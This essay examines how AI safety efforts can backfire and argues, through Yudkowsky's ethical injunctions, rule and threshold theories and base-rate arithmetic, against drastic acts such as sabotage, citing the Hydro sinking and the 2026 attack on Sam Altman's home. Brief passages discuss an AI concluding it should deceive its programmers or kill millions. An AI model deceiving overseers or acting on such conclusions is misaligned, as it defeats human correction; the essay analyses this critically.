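# Defenses against self-defeating action in AI safety: rules, integrity, reversibility and scrutiny

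## What it means for an effort to bring about its opposite

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm on the scale of human extinction. People in the field do technical research, draft laws and campaign, and many work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Some of what they do may make AI more dangerous than it would otherwise be. For instance, a warning that a technology will confer enormous power also reaches people who want that power.

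Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, calls this kind of outcome pessimization, the opposite of optimization. The idea is older than the term. People have long said that someone is their own worst enemy, and the historian Robert Conquest joked that a bureaucracy makes most sense if you assume its enemies run it. Ngo's contribution was to sort the cases by mechanism and suggest that certain character traits protect against many of them at once. Other possible defenses are fixed rules against drastic means, a preference for steps that are reversible or taken jointly with others, and various ways of looking for flaws in a plan before acting on it.

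To pessimize is to bring about the opposite of one's goal, rather than merely fail to reach it. A group that campaigns for a law requiring safety tests on new AI models has failed if no law passes and nothing else changes, but it has pessimized if the campaign irritates legislators so much that they forbid regulators to require any tests. If the group's fundraising draws money away from a malaria charity, that is a side effect, possibly a bad one, because the group's goal had nothing to do with malaria. Ngo (2026) explained under the opening post of *What just happened?*, a series on the recent history of the field, that pessimizing means pushing toward the worst possible result, not necessarily reaching it.

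Ngo gives two reasons for singling out this kind of side effect. The mechanisms behind it recur across different goals, so they are worth studying together. People are also bad at seeing it in their own case, because the more they fear failing, the more they feel that something must be done, and the less they want to imagine that what they do could make matters worse.

### Enemies, borrowed tools and coalitions that fear success

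In direct pessimization, one party chooses its actions by how much they hurt an enemy, because the hurt is its means to something else. Ngo counts punishing burglars to frighten other burglars, because the deterrence works through their suffering, but not locking them up so that they cannot burgle, because then their suffering is incidental. Revenge, threats and sadism all drive this kind of harm, which tends to provoke more of the same, as when sanctions between states lead to a blockade and then to war.

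*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a possible case in AI safety. People who warn about AI have faced a wave of online attacks, including accusations that they are running a paid influence campaign, and the article reports that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying the attacks. The damage to the critics' reputations fits the definition, since the attacks work by discrediting them. The damage to safety fits less well, because a company that wants no regulation would presumably be just as content if its critics went quiet. Direct pessimization is also something A does to B, so it is self-defeating only where B's conduct invited the attack or made it easier.

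Indirect pessimization can happen without anyone wishing the group harm. People working towards a goal build arguments and tools, and others use these for the opposite purpose. Sometimes naming the goal is enough to give others the idea. For example, biologists who want to prevent mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which might be catastrophic if they spread) have to tell people that it is possible. An argument can also motivate both sides if not everyone values the benefit it promises. Someone who defends universities on the ground that higher education makes people more progressive also gives opponents of progressivism a reason to cut universities.

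A tool can increase the danger it was built to reduce if its misuse adds more risk than the tool removes. Ngo's example is a system for deflecting asteroids. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic impact in the next century is one in a million and that the system would prevent nine in ten such impacts. It would then reduce the risk by 0.9 in a million. But a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. If the chance that somebody does this, maliciously or in a war, is greater than 0.9 in a million, the system makes the planet less safe. If the original risk were lower, an even smaller chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit.

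Most accusations against AI safety are of this indirect kind. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the coalition trying to slow AI down has so far only sped it up. Ngo's explanation is that early advocates were good at raising alarm but had few useful actions to suggest to the people they alarmed, so much of the energy went into founding AI companies.

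In perverse pessimization, the group itself works against its stated goal. Ngo offers two causes. The first is fear of success. A coalition's standing, and perhaps its existence, depends on the problem it was set up to solve, so a solution threatens it, especially one from outsiders that shows the coalition's own methods were not working. Ngo's example is the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power. The second cause is that members can rise by openly defying the group's values, because doing so shows power. Once enough powerful members do this, the rest learn to punish anyone who still takes the official goal seriously, and whistleblowers suffer for upholding their institution's own stated rules.

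Econlib's *Activism and Institutional Gresham's Law* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a less psychological explanation. Gresham's law says that bad money drives out good. The article applies this to movements, arguing that selection favours people for whom being an activist is central to who they are, so they come to dominate even if they were few at the start. This can happen without anyone fearing success, although a movement full of such people has an obvious reason to fear it.

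The nearest candidate in AI safety is the charge by Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. Closeness to the companies alone would be an ordinary conflict of interest, but openness to a handover, if Williams is right about it, would make the case perverse, because part of a movement against losing control to AI would be content to lose it.

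### Whether these are only ordinary failures

Sorting cases this way requires a lot of guessing about motives. Environmentalists, for example, may have opposed nuclear power because they feared a solution, or because they sincerely thought reactors were dangerous. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, examines three of his cases (the Bolsheviks, the environmentalists and AI safety) and finds that more ordinary explanations account for most of what happened.

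A movement can seem to bring about the opposite of its aim without any hidden wish to fail. Activists sometimes lose to powerful adversaries, and from outside they seem to have been involved in the result. On this reading, the Bolsheviks got rid of the Tsar but could not stop another tyrannical class from forming in a country that had always tended to produce one. Activists are also sometimes wrong, and in some fields a single large mistake wipes out years of good work. Any popular cause also attracts opportunists, such as homeowners who claim to care about nature only when someone proposes to build next door. The critic doubts even the standard example, because Britain also struggles to build reservoirs and houses, including where environmentalists play no part.

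The critic's more serious complaint is that Ngo measures real movements against an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. Suppose protesters want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. They can ally with people who care about carbon emissions, wildlife or the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who hate all big companies. They do not know how many of these allies they need to win, and either accepting everyone or turning some away can look like self-sabotage afterwards. If they accept everyone, the countryside lovers will be campaigning against a solar farm next year, but if they turn the countryside lovers away, they may lose the next moor to farmers.

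So the critic proposes another test, which is whether the movement did worse than whatever would have replaced it. The Bolsheviks probably did worse, while the answer is unclear for organised environmentalism. The critic thinks AI safety did much better, because the alternative would have been a set of optimistic futurists who barely noticed the danger.

This last verdict leaves open whether the movement backfired. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 percent with no movement of any kind, 12 percent with the actual movement and 15 percent with the futurists. The actual movement would then be better than its replacement but would still have raised the risk it set out to lower. An effort backfires when it makes the outcome worse than it would have been without the effort. Whether it is "worse than replacement" depends on a comparison with a rival effort, which is more useful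 for someone deciding whether to disband a movement. Someone deciding whether to take a particular step usually needs the comparison with no effort, since the alternative is often that nobody takes the step.

The critic also expects the label to do harm if it spreads. It would let people who never tried anything look down on people who tried and failed. It would stop inquiry, because "they pessimized" sounds like an explanation but isn't one. It would also discourage careful readers from acting, though they are the people most likely to do better than average.

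In his reply to the critic, Ngo conceded much of this. He agreed that the concept is dangerous and that people could use it to demoralise others. He also recognised the complaint about imaginary comparisons, having made it himself against "Moloch", a popular name among rationalist writers for coordination failures. He granted that "don't pessimize" is a poor guide to action because it gives people something to avoid but no goal, and a community that followed it would probably spend its time trading accusations. He would like people to tell one another "be virtuous" and almost never "stop pessimizing". He sees the concept as a way to explain why virtue is worth the effort. He hopes to formalise the mechanisms, and added that failing to do so should count against the idea.

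This exchange leaves a fairly modest claim. As the critic restated it, activists often work among adversaries, where a small error does far more damage than it would elsewhere, and the word is useful if one remedy works for most of the varied cases. The prediction that one remedy will work for most cases could be false. If every kind of backfire needed its own remedy, a list of ordinary failures would be just as useful.

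In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo uses the concept to argue that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals cannot be trusted with great power. He applies this to alignment researchers, whose declared plan was to advance the control of AI faster than its abilities, though he does not claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. Judging this charge again requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Commenters on the series' opening post asked what the balance between control and ability would have been with no public alignment research, and one offered the rival explanation that advancing abilities was much easier. If no available route would have led to a better balance, the bad balance is weak evidence about the character of the people who tried. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*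 (2026) responds to Ngo by looking for strategies that the field could have followed instead.

### Calculation, rules and character

Ngo's appeal to virtue reflects an old disagreement in ethics about how to choose between actions. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a researcher is considering publishing a method for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models. If it helps, it lowers the danger by one unit; if developers use it to find and improve those abilities, it raises the danger by four. With a 10 percent chance of backfire, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or +0.5, and the researcher should publish. With a 30 percent chance, it is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, and the researcher should not. The decision depends entirely on the estimated chance of backfire, which is the number that fear and ambition are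 most likely to distort.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes, so a consequentialist will normally want to do a calculation like this one. A side constraint limits the means a person may use, whatever the goal. For example, it might forbid lying even to prevent a disaster. Deontological theories are built on such constraints, while virtue ethics starts from traits of character. In *Aligning to Virtues*, an essay about which values to give AI systems, Ngo (2026) uses honesty to illustrate the difference. Someone who only follows a rule against lying can still mislead people with true statements, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others have understood correctly.

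A consequentialist commenter on that essay objected that people want whoever runs aviation safety to keep planes from crashing, and that admirable character is beside the point. Another commenter replied that a powerful machine whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane. The first commenter called this a caricature of consequentialism. It is one, but it shows how much depends on specifying the right outcome.

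Rules and virtues are also not obviously harder to bend than calculations of consequences. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective observed that people can pick whichever principle suits them, and that members of a group who all prize integrity may disagree completely about what it requires. The reply was that once a community has settled on a set of principles, changing them is hard and other people notice. Forecasts of consequences change all the time for good reasons, so a change made for a bad reason is easy to hide among them, even from oneself. This seems right, but it mainly supports principles that a group adopted publicly before it was tempted to bend them, rather than ones that somebody discovers midway through an argument.

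### What each defense could block

The proposed defenses do not all address the same mechanism. The table shows where each could and could not help, as inferred from the definitions.

| Defense | Could block | Could not block |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules against drastic means | Direct: opponents have less to retaliate against | Perverse: a coalition can obey every rule and still work against its goal |
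| Honesty and kept promises | Perverse: a gap between stated and real aims shows sooner | Indirect: a true warning still reaches people who will misuse it |
| Moves that can be undone | Indirect, if the group can withdraw the tool or policy | Indirect, if an idea is already in circulation |
| Acting with others | Indirect: one overconfident member cannot release something alone | Perverse: partners may share the same fear of success |
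| Attacks on one's own plans | Indirect, and direct where critics foresee an enemy's response | Perverse: the group can pick tame critics or ignore good ones |
| Written predictions of backfire | Perverse: a reversal is harder to explain away later | Direct: an enemy acts all the same |

Perverse pessimization is the hardest kind for a group to defend against from within, because the people who would have to apply the defense have come to fear the goal. Ngo looks outside the group, to whistleblowers who expose a failing institution and healthier rivals that displace it, though waiting for a rival doesn't help when the institution is a government.

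Every row has gaps, so it makes sense to use several defenses together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this approach for AI safety techniques. Every technique fails under some conditions, so the field has increasingly turned to layering them, but how much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two defenses that each miss one backfire in five will together miss one in twenty-five if their misses are unrelated, but still one in five if both fail for the same reason. Fear is an obvious shared cause of failure in movements, since a group frightened enough to bend its rules is probably also too frightened to listen to its critics.

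### Three grades of evidence

Much of what people say about backfire in AI safety rests on argument alone. For example, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe) argues that more capable laboratories advance faster, and that cautious laboratories advance more slowly than reckless ones, which are also more likely to kill everyone. Without strong advocacy and policy work, it continues, only cautious laboratories will adopt the safety measures that researchers invent, so safety research slows down the wrong laboratories and leaves a more reckless one in the lead. The steps follow from one another, but the argument includes no measurements of any of them, and the premise that cautious laboratories advance more slowly could easily be wrong. Some techniques that began as alignment research made chatbots more useful,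 which would help a cautious company keep its lead. An argument of this kind can show that a backfire is possible, but not how likely it is.

Findings from other fields provide stronger evidence. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) reports research in which extreme protest tactics drew attention to a cause while reducing public support for it. This is evidence about real people, but applying it to AI requires a further argument, because a few companies and governments may matter more there than public opinion does.

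The best evidence comes from AI safety itself. Researchers can test whether a safety technique backfires by comparing a model that received it with one that did not. Evidence about other efforts is scarce because there is usually no such comparison. For example, nobody can observe how the last fifteen years would have gone without the AI safety movement.

Whatever the grade, judging a defense means asking the question that the critic put to Ngo about what would have happened otherwise. This is especially hard to answer for defenses, because one that works leaves very little evidence. A researcher replying to Ngo's essay on pragmatism recalled a retreat in early 2023 at which a small research group, ACS, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group saw that these were easy gains, published nothing about them and went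 back to theory. It got almost no credit for this and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Others developed such methods anyway, so it isn't clear that the group's silence delayed anything.

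## Rules against drastic means, and why one would keep them when the sums say otherwise

On the figures given earlier, the researcher with a method for detecting dangerous abilities should publish it if the chance of backfire is below 20 percent. Deciding this way is sensible for publishing but dangerous for sabotage, fraud or killing, because someone who is frightened enough of AI can usually find an estimate that would justify them. *Deontology and virtue ethics as effective theories*, an essay for effective altruists, reports that rapid advances in machine learning and gloomy assessments of alignment research by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, led some people to propose extreme acts. The essay does not specify the acts but compares them to sabotaging other people's work. Yudkowsky had strongly warned readers against such acts.

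A fixed rule excludes drastic acts before anyone calculates whether they would do more good than harm. People who accept the same rule may disagree about why it holds, and their reasons determine when they would allow exceptions.

### Four reasons for one prohibition

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, defended rules such as the one against killing an innocent person for a good cause as side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists him among those who think that nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents for someone else's benefit without consent. On this view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones. Nor may anyone kill one innocent person to stop others from killing five. Critics find this odd, since five killings seem worse than one. A defender can reply that wrongs to separate people do not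 add up, because nobody suffers the total. But then it is hard to explain why anyone should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which most people think permissible.

On a threshold view, the rule has great weight but can be broken when enough is at stake. Someone with this view might refuse to kill one person to save five, but do it to save a million. Nozick may have been drawn to this view. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that one of Nozick's footnotes comes close to retracting the absolutism of the main text.

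A rule consequentialist keeps the rule because following it produces better results over many cases than judging each case separately. *Deontology and virtue ethics as effective theories* argues that nobody can predict the consequences of a single act very well, but the results of applying a rule many times are easier to predict and check. It compares such rules to Newtonian mechanics, which is less accurate than quantum theory but far more practical for a gunner aiming with a pocket calculator.

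In *Ethical Injunctions*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky proposes that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is right.

The four positions would diverge if someone had an infallible adviser. Suppose the adviser tells them that killing one innocent person will save a thousand others. Nozick's constraint still forbids the killing. A threshold view permits it if a thousand lives are enough. A rule consequentialist has to ask whether a general practice of obeying such advisers would turn out well. The injunction no longer applies, because it was only meant to guard against mistakes. Since nobody has such an adviser, the four positions forbid almost the same acts in practice, and they differ mostly when somebody argues for an exception.

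### Why the conclusion is evidence of a mistake

Yudkowsky's argument has two premises, the first of which is about bias. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans evolved to think themselves morally better than whoever holds power, and to abuse power once they have it, because ancestors who did this left more descendants. Would-be rulers need not plan any of this. They sincerely believe that taking over would be best for everyone, and to them this seems a plain observation about the world. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware.

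He argues for it from evolution and offers no measurements. The argument also depends on the direction of the bias. He notes that creatures who overestimated the harm their self-serving acts did to others would need the opposite rule, and his example is creatures who refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Sabotage in the name of AI safety may not be self-serving either, since it is more likely to lead to prison than to power. But a person can want to be the hero who saved the world, or want relief from fear, and either wish could distort the estimate.

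The other premise is that some kinds of act occasionally go wrong on a huge scale, for reasons missing from the actor's model of the situation. Yudkowsky calls these black swan bets. They may succeed several times before one failure wipes out all the gains. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until its holder finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor. Lies carry a similar risk, because the liar has to protect them from every fact and every method of inquiry that might expose them. A saboteur might predict the damage to a laboratory but fail to consider how legislators, rival companies and former allies would respond.

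If both premises hold, people conclude that an atrocity is justified much more often than that is true, so someone who reaches this conclusion has probably made an error in their reasoning.

Yudkowsky argues that an unfinished AI should shut down if it decides that deceiving its programmers is right, because an AI that reaches this conclusion probably has the wrong goals. The shutdown has to be automatic, since an AI with the wrong goals would probably decide against it if it could reconsider. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, makes the same inference about an AI that wants to kill millions of people. It might be right that the killing is for the best, but it is far more likely to have the wrong goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly expects that much of the safety that comes from an AI's motivations will depend on the AI rejecting rogue acts as such, rather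 than on it sharing human long-term aims.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose 1 in 100 drastic plans would do good. The people who draw them up review each one sincerely, and they approve 90 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, they approve 90 of the 100 good ones and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 approved plans, or about 8 percent, are good.

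Now suppose that a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good. If people carry out all the approved plans, they gain 90 units and lose 9,900, a loss of about 9 units per plan. With 90 good plans approved, they would break even only if the review approved just 9 of the 9,900 bad ones, or 1 in 1,100. People should therefore set the rule aside only if the review approves a smaller share than that, which is less than about 1/110 as many bad plans as the review in the example approves.

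Both of Yudkowsky's premises make the expected outcome worse. If fear pushes the approval rate for bad plans from 10 percent to 50 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the approved plans are good. The possibility of an unforeseen disaster raises the average harm from a mistake. But even an unbiased review that makes ordinary errors approves mostly bad plans when good plans are rare enough, so the case for the rule could hold even if his evolutionary account of corrupted hardware were false.

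Nobody has measured the figure of 1 in 100, and research on whether violence sets causes back is only indirect evidence about it. But even if half of all drastic plans were good, acting on every approved one would do slightly more harm than good, because 500 mistakes at ten units each would outweigh 4,500 successes. The result depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake did only as much harm as a success does good, acting would be beneficial on balance once more than 1 in 10 drastic plans were good. Anyone who rejects the rule therefore has to argue that good drastic plans are common, that mistakes do little harm or that the review is exceptionally accurate.

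### Three objections

Yudkowsky argues that a person who knows about these errors and redoes the calculation to allow for them can still get it wrong, because reasoning about one's own reasoning can fail in the same way. He would not want an AI that had just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips to judge for itself whether the warnings against doing so applied.

Suppose a second review is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated. Plans that pass both are good 45 percent of the time. After three such reviews the figure is 88 percent, and after four it is above 98 percent, which is more than the 91 percent needed. Enough independent reviews could therefore justify an exception. But a frightened planner who reviews the same plan four times will mostly repeat the same mistakes, so the figure will stay close to 8 percent. The planner also has to estimate how often they approve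 bad plans, and someone who wrongly puts this at 1 in 10,000 will calculate that the plan is almost certainly good.

The objection is therefore right that a calculation can account for bias, but the timing matters. A person can do the calculation calmly in advance, and on the figures above the answer is to adopt the rule. Yudkowsky grants that people may sometimes be wiser than the ethics they grew up with, but he thinks they should not leave that question until they are tempted. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules.

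Someone could accept all this and still object that human extinction is so bad that no rule could matter beside it. But higher stakes don't change the calculation if they increase the gains and losses equally. If a successful plan would make extinction less likely and a failed one would make it more likely, the planner needs the same odds as before. The objection works only if the plan's worst result is small compared with the gain from success. At 8 percent, acting is worthwhile if a mistake does less than one-eleventh as much harm as a success does good. Some minor rule-breaking may meet this condition. It is harder to believe that sabotage or killing does, because the black swan premise implies that planners cannot foresee the worst result using their own model.

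The appeal to extinction may also justify too much. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, expected value calculations let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh any certain good, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. An atrocity with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity's entire future might then be obligatory. Most people would conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong, but it is hard to say where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two standard remedies, both with serious problems. Ignoring tiny probabilities lets many small risks accumulate into a large one. Putting a ceiling on value suggests that saving a third person counts for less because someone has already saved two others. So the extinction objection defeats a rule that claims to hold whatever the stakes, but it gives much less help to someone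 with a particular plan, who still has to explain why the plan is not one of the 92 percent.

The last objection is that choosing rules by their results is itself a calculation, so the rule has no more authority than the sums it replaces. Yudkowsky accepts that it is a calculation, and calls his position consequentialism one level up, for beings who know that they cannot trust their decisions in the moment. The calculation behind a rule is also more reliable than one made in the moment, because someone choosing a rule considers many cases, can look at history, and is not yet attached to any particular plan. The objection does show that the rule depends on facts. If drastic plans usually worked, the same reasoning would support them, whereas Nozick's constraint would not change.

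This dependence also creates a practical problem for consequentialists, because their theory implies that exceptions could exist. *Deontology and virtue ethics as effective theories* reports that its author was most prone to confused calculation when consequentialism seemed the only sensible theory. An addendum, written after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, objects to calling the mistake "naive" consequentialism, because clever people who have thought about something for a few hours never think the word applies to them.

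### The sinking of the Hydro

During the Second World War, Germany's attempt to achieve a nuclear chain reaction depended on heavy water from a captured plant in Norway. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs slipped aboard the Hydro, a Norwegian ferry carrying a shipment of the water. When the ferry's watchman found them, Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed at once to overlook them. Yudkowsky, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, reports that Haukelid considered warning the watchman, decided that this might endanger the mission, and only thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died and twenty-nine survived.

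Haukelid had knowingly risked the life of an innocent man who had just helped him. Yudkowsky tells the story right after stating his rule against murdering innocent people who have helped you. He cannot bring himself to condemn the sinking, though he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb even without it.

Different reasons for the rule lead to different verdicts in this case. If the constraint is only against using people, the drownings do not break it, because the heavy water would have sunk just as well with nobody on board. The saboteurs did use the watchman's silence, which they got by lying to him. So this version forbids the lie but not the deaths, which seems backwards. A broader constraint against violating anyone's rights would presumably forbid both.

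Applying a threshold view requires an estimate of how much the sinking reduced the chance of a German bomb. Suppose that such a bomb would have killed 100,000 people. Counting only lives, the sinking was worth eighteen deaths if it reduced the chance by more than about 1 in 5,600. If each innocent death that the saboteurs caused counts a hundred times as much as one they failed to prevent, the reduction has to be more than about 1 in 56. The claim that Germany "very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway" doesn't settle whether the reduction was large enough in either case.

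A single success would not refute the injunction. As Yudkowsky says about lottery tickets, some win, but that doesn't mean you had good reason to buy one. It is also unclear whether this case was a success, since Germany might have failed anyway, in which case eighteen people died for very little.

The case does more damage by showing how much the estimated odds of success depend on which plans the planner counts as similar. Plans to sink an enemy's weapons material in wartime may succeed far more often than 1 time in 100. But anyone can claim that their own plan belongs to a better class, and someone who thinks an AI company is more dangerous than Nazi Germany will cite the sinking of the Hydro. The comparison is poor. The heavy water was a physical shipment, and sinking it could hardly have helped the German programme. An AI company can keep copies of its models elsewhere, and an attack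 could win it public sympathy and government protection. But people have to use their own judgment to see this, and the injunction was supposed to protect them from relying on it.

Other rules have a similar weakness, because a determined person can often redescribe an act so that the rule no longer covers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rules against intending harm, which someone can get around by finding another purpose for the act and treating the harm as merely foreseen.

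Yudkowsky allows that the injunction may have exceptions. He doubts that he can endorse any rule as binding in every possible state of knowledge, because nothing guarantees that the rule would always be right. He comes closest to doing so with the rule against self-deception, and he knows of nobody who knowingly faced an exception to it. The rule against killing is better understood as a very strong presumption, and he gives no formula for when it stops applying.

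### When a forbidden act is only possible

A philosopher might try to remove the uncertainty by stipulating that killing one person will definitely save five. Yudkowsky imagines replying that humans, with their corrupted hardware, can never know this. He then calls the reply a dodge, since people do have to make such choices. Every legal system, for example, jails some innocent people in order to catch the guilty.

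This example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a rule is absolute. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. As Huemer argues, there are three ways to apply this to a defendant who might be innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never punish anyone, and a similar rule about promises would forbid almost everything, since you might always have forgotten one. This is the abstract form of the charge that harm-avoiding rules lead to paralysis. If only certain innocence rules out punishment, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is to set a limit on the acceptable probability. (This is not the threshold view described earlier, which concerns how much is at stake.)

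In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed that a rule with a probability limit can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Tarsney (2018) retells their case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's rule permits killing deliberate attackers but forbids killing people who are unaware of the danger they pose. Suppose the marksman may act only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 10 percent, and each skier independently has a 9 percent chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91 × 0.91, or about 17 percent.

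Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that the problem disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 9 percent chance of wrongful death, which is within the limit, so neither is entitled to object. Huemer objects to this kind of solution with a case about a soldier in a just war. One tactic would kill a single person who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another would destroy one of ten cities, picked at random, and kill a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk, so with a limit of 10 percent the soldier would have to destroy a city rather than kill the one person. This seems to me decisive against a limit that applies only to individual risks.

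Tarsney tries to explain where a probability limit could come from. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but half-remember promising to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 and painting 5, but keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss. If there is a 50 percent chance that you promised, painting and the game are equally likely to be worth at least 20, and painting is at least as likely to reach every other level, so painting dominates and you should paint. If the chance is 49 percent, the game is more likely to reach 20, and painting no longer dominates. In the simplest cases, the limit is one half.

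This avoids an arbitrary number but is very permissive. A judge could convict someone with a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that dominance sets only a minimum, and that deontologists can add stricter principles. For the skiers, he proposes judging each choice separately, so that the marksman may shoot both, even with one bullet. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, there is only one choice to judge, and the marksman may not shoot. So the marksman may kill both only if it was possible to shoot them one at a time, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

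Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that moral rules govern intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person is performing, so a rule about killing need not become a rule about probabilities of killing. For example, driving a truck across farmland where children often play is wrong, but it may be required to deliver food during a famine, at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. Tenenbaum accepts that likelihood sometimes matters, but denies that the driver has to multiply it by the badness of a death. This fits how people ordinarily think about risk, though someone deciding about an unfamiliar technology may have no settled sense of which risks are reckless.

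Barrington proposes a more mechanical solution for AI systems. The system calculates how badly each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and considers other benefits only when acts have equal rounded results. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a 1 percent chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1 percent chance of killing a thousand people is ten expected deaths, which rounding leaves unchanged.

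Rounding small risks down to zero leads to a strange pattern of choices. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie should not pull if he knows that the first chamber is loaded, because he would certainly kill her, or if he knows that it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. Yet if he doesn't know, he should pull. Barrington thinks an agent with absolute duties can accept this. Repeated small risks are harder to handle. Barrington suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken some, but this resembles a proposal that Huemer had criticised, under which a juror who had helped convict one doubtful defendant would need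 stronger proof against the next.

Huemer's solution gives the rule a large but finite weight, so a 10 percent chance of breaking it counts one-tenth as much as certainly breaking it. *Absolutism and its Limits*, by Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, instead suggests limiting the total value of minor goods, so that no number of minor ailments outweighs a life but a small enough risk to a life can be worth taking. Tarsney thinks that finite weights give up most of what made deontology distinctive.

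Yudkowsky's injunction avoids the problem because it gives no act infinite weight. Its probability threshold depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of a success. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the planner needs to be about 91 percent sure, after allowing for error. Two unrelated acts that each pass this test also pass it together, since their expected values add. But unlike Nozick's constraint, the injunction does not protect an innocent person once it is beyond reasonable doubt that their death would save many others.

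## Whether violence and disruption set a cause back

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he had come to kill Altman and carried a document urging others to attack AI executives and investors. The document referred to humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

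He also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry from 19 years to life in prison. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to Rodriguez (2026), *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and no verdict is known. If the lawyer is right, the attack is weak evidence of how most people who fear AI reason, and a rule against drastic means might not have stopped him.

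It is hard to say whether the attack is part of a pattern. Two days later, somebody fired a gun near Altman's property. Axios counted this as a second attack on the home in *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* that it was unclear whether the shooting was related to Altman. In the days before the firebombing, someone had shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre, and the councillor found a note opposing data centres. Even so, Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence.

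The main campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, also had to explain its connection to the suspect, who had belonged to its public chat server for about two years. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages there, received a warning for one of them, and never held a role or attended an event. Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at company offices, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

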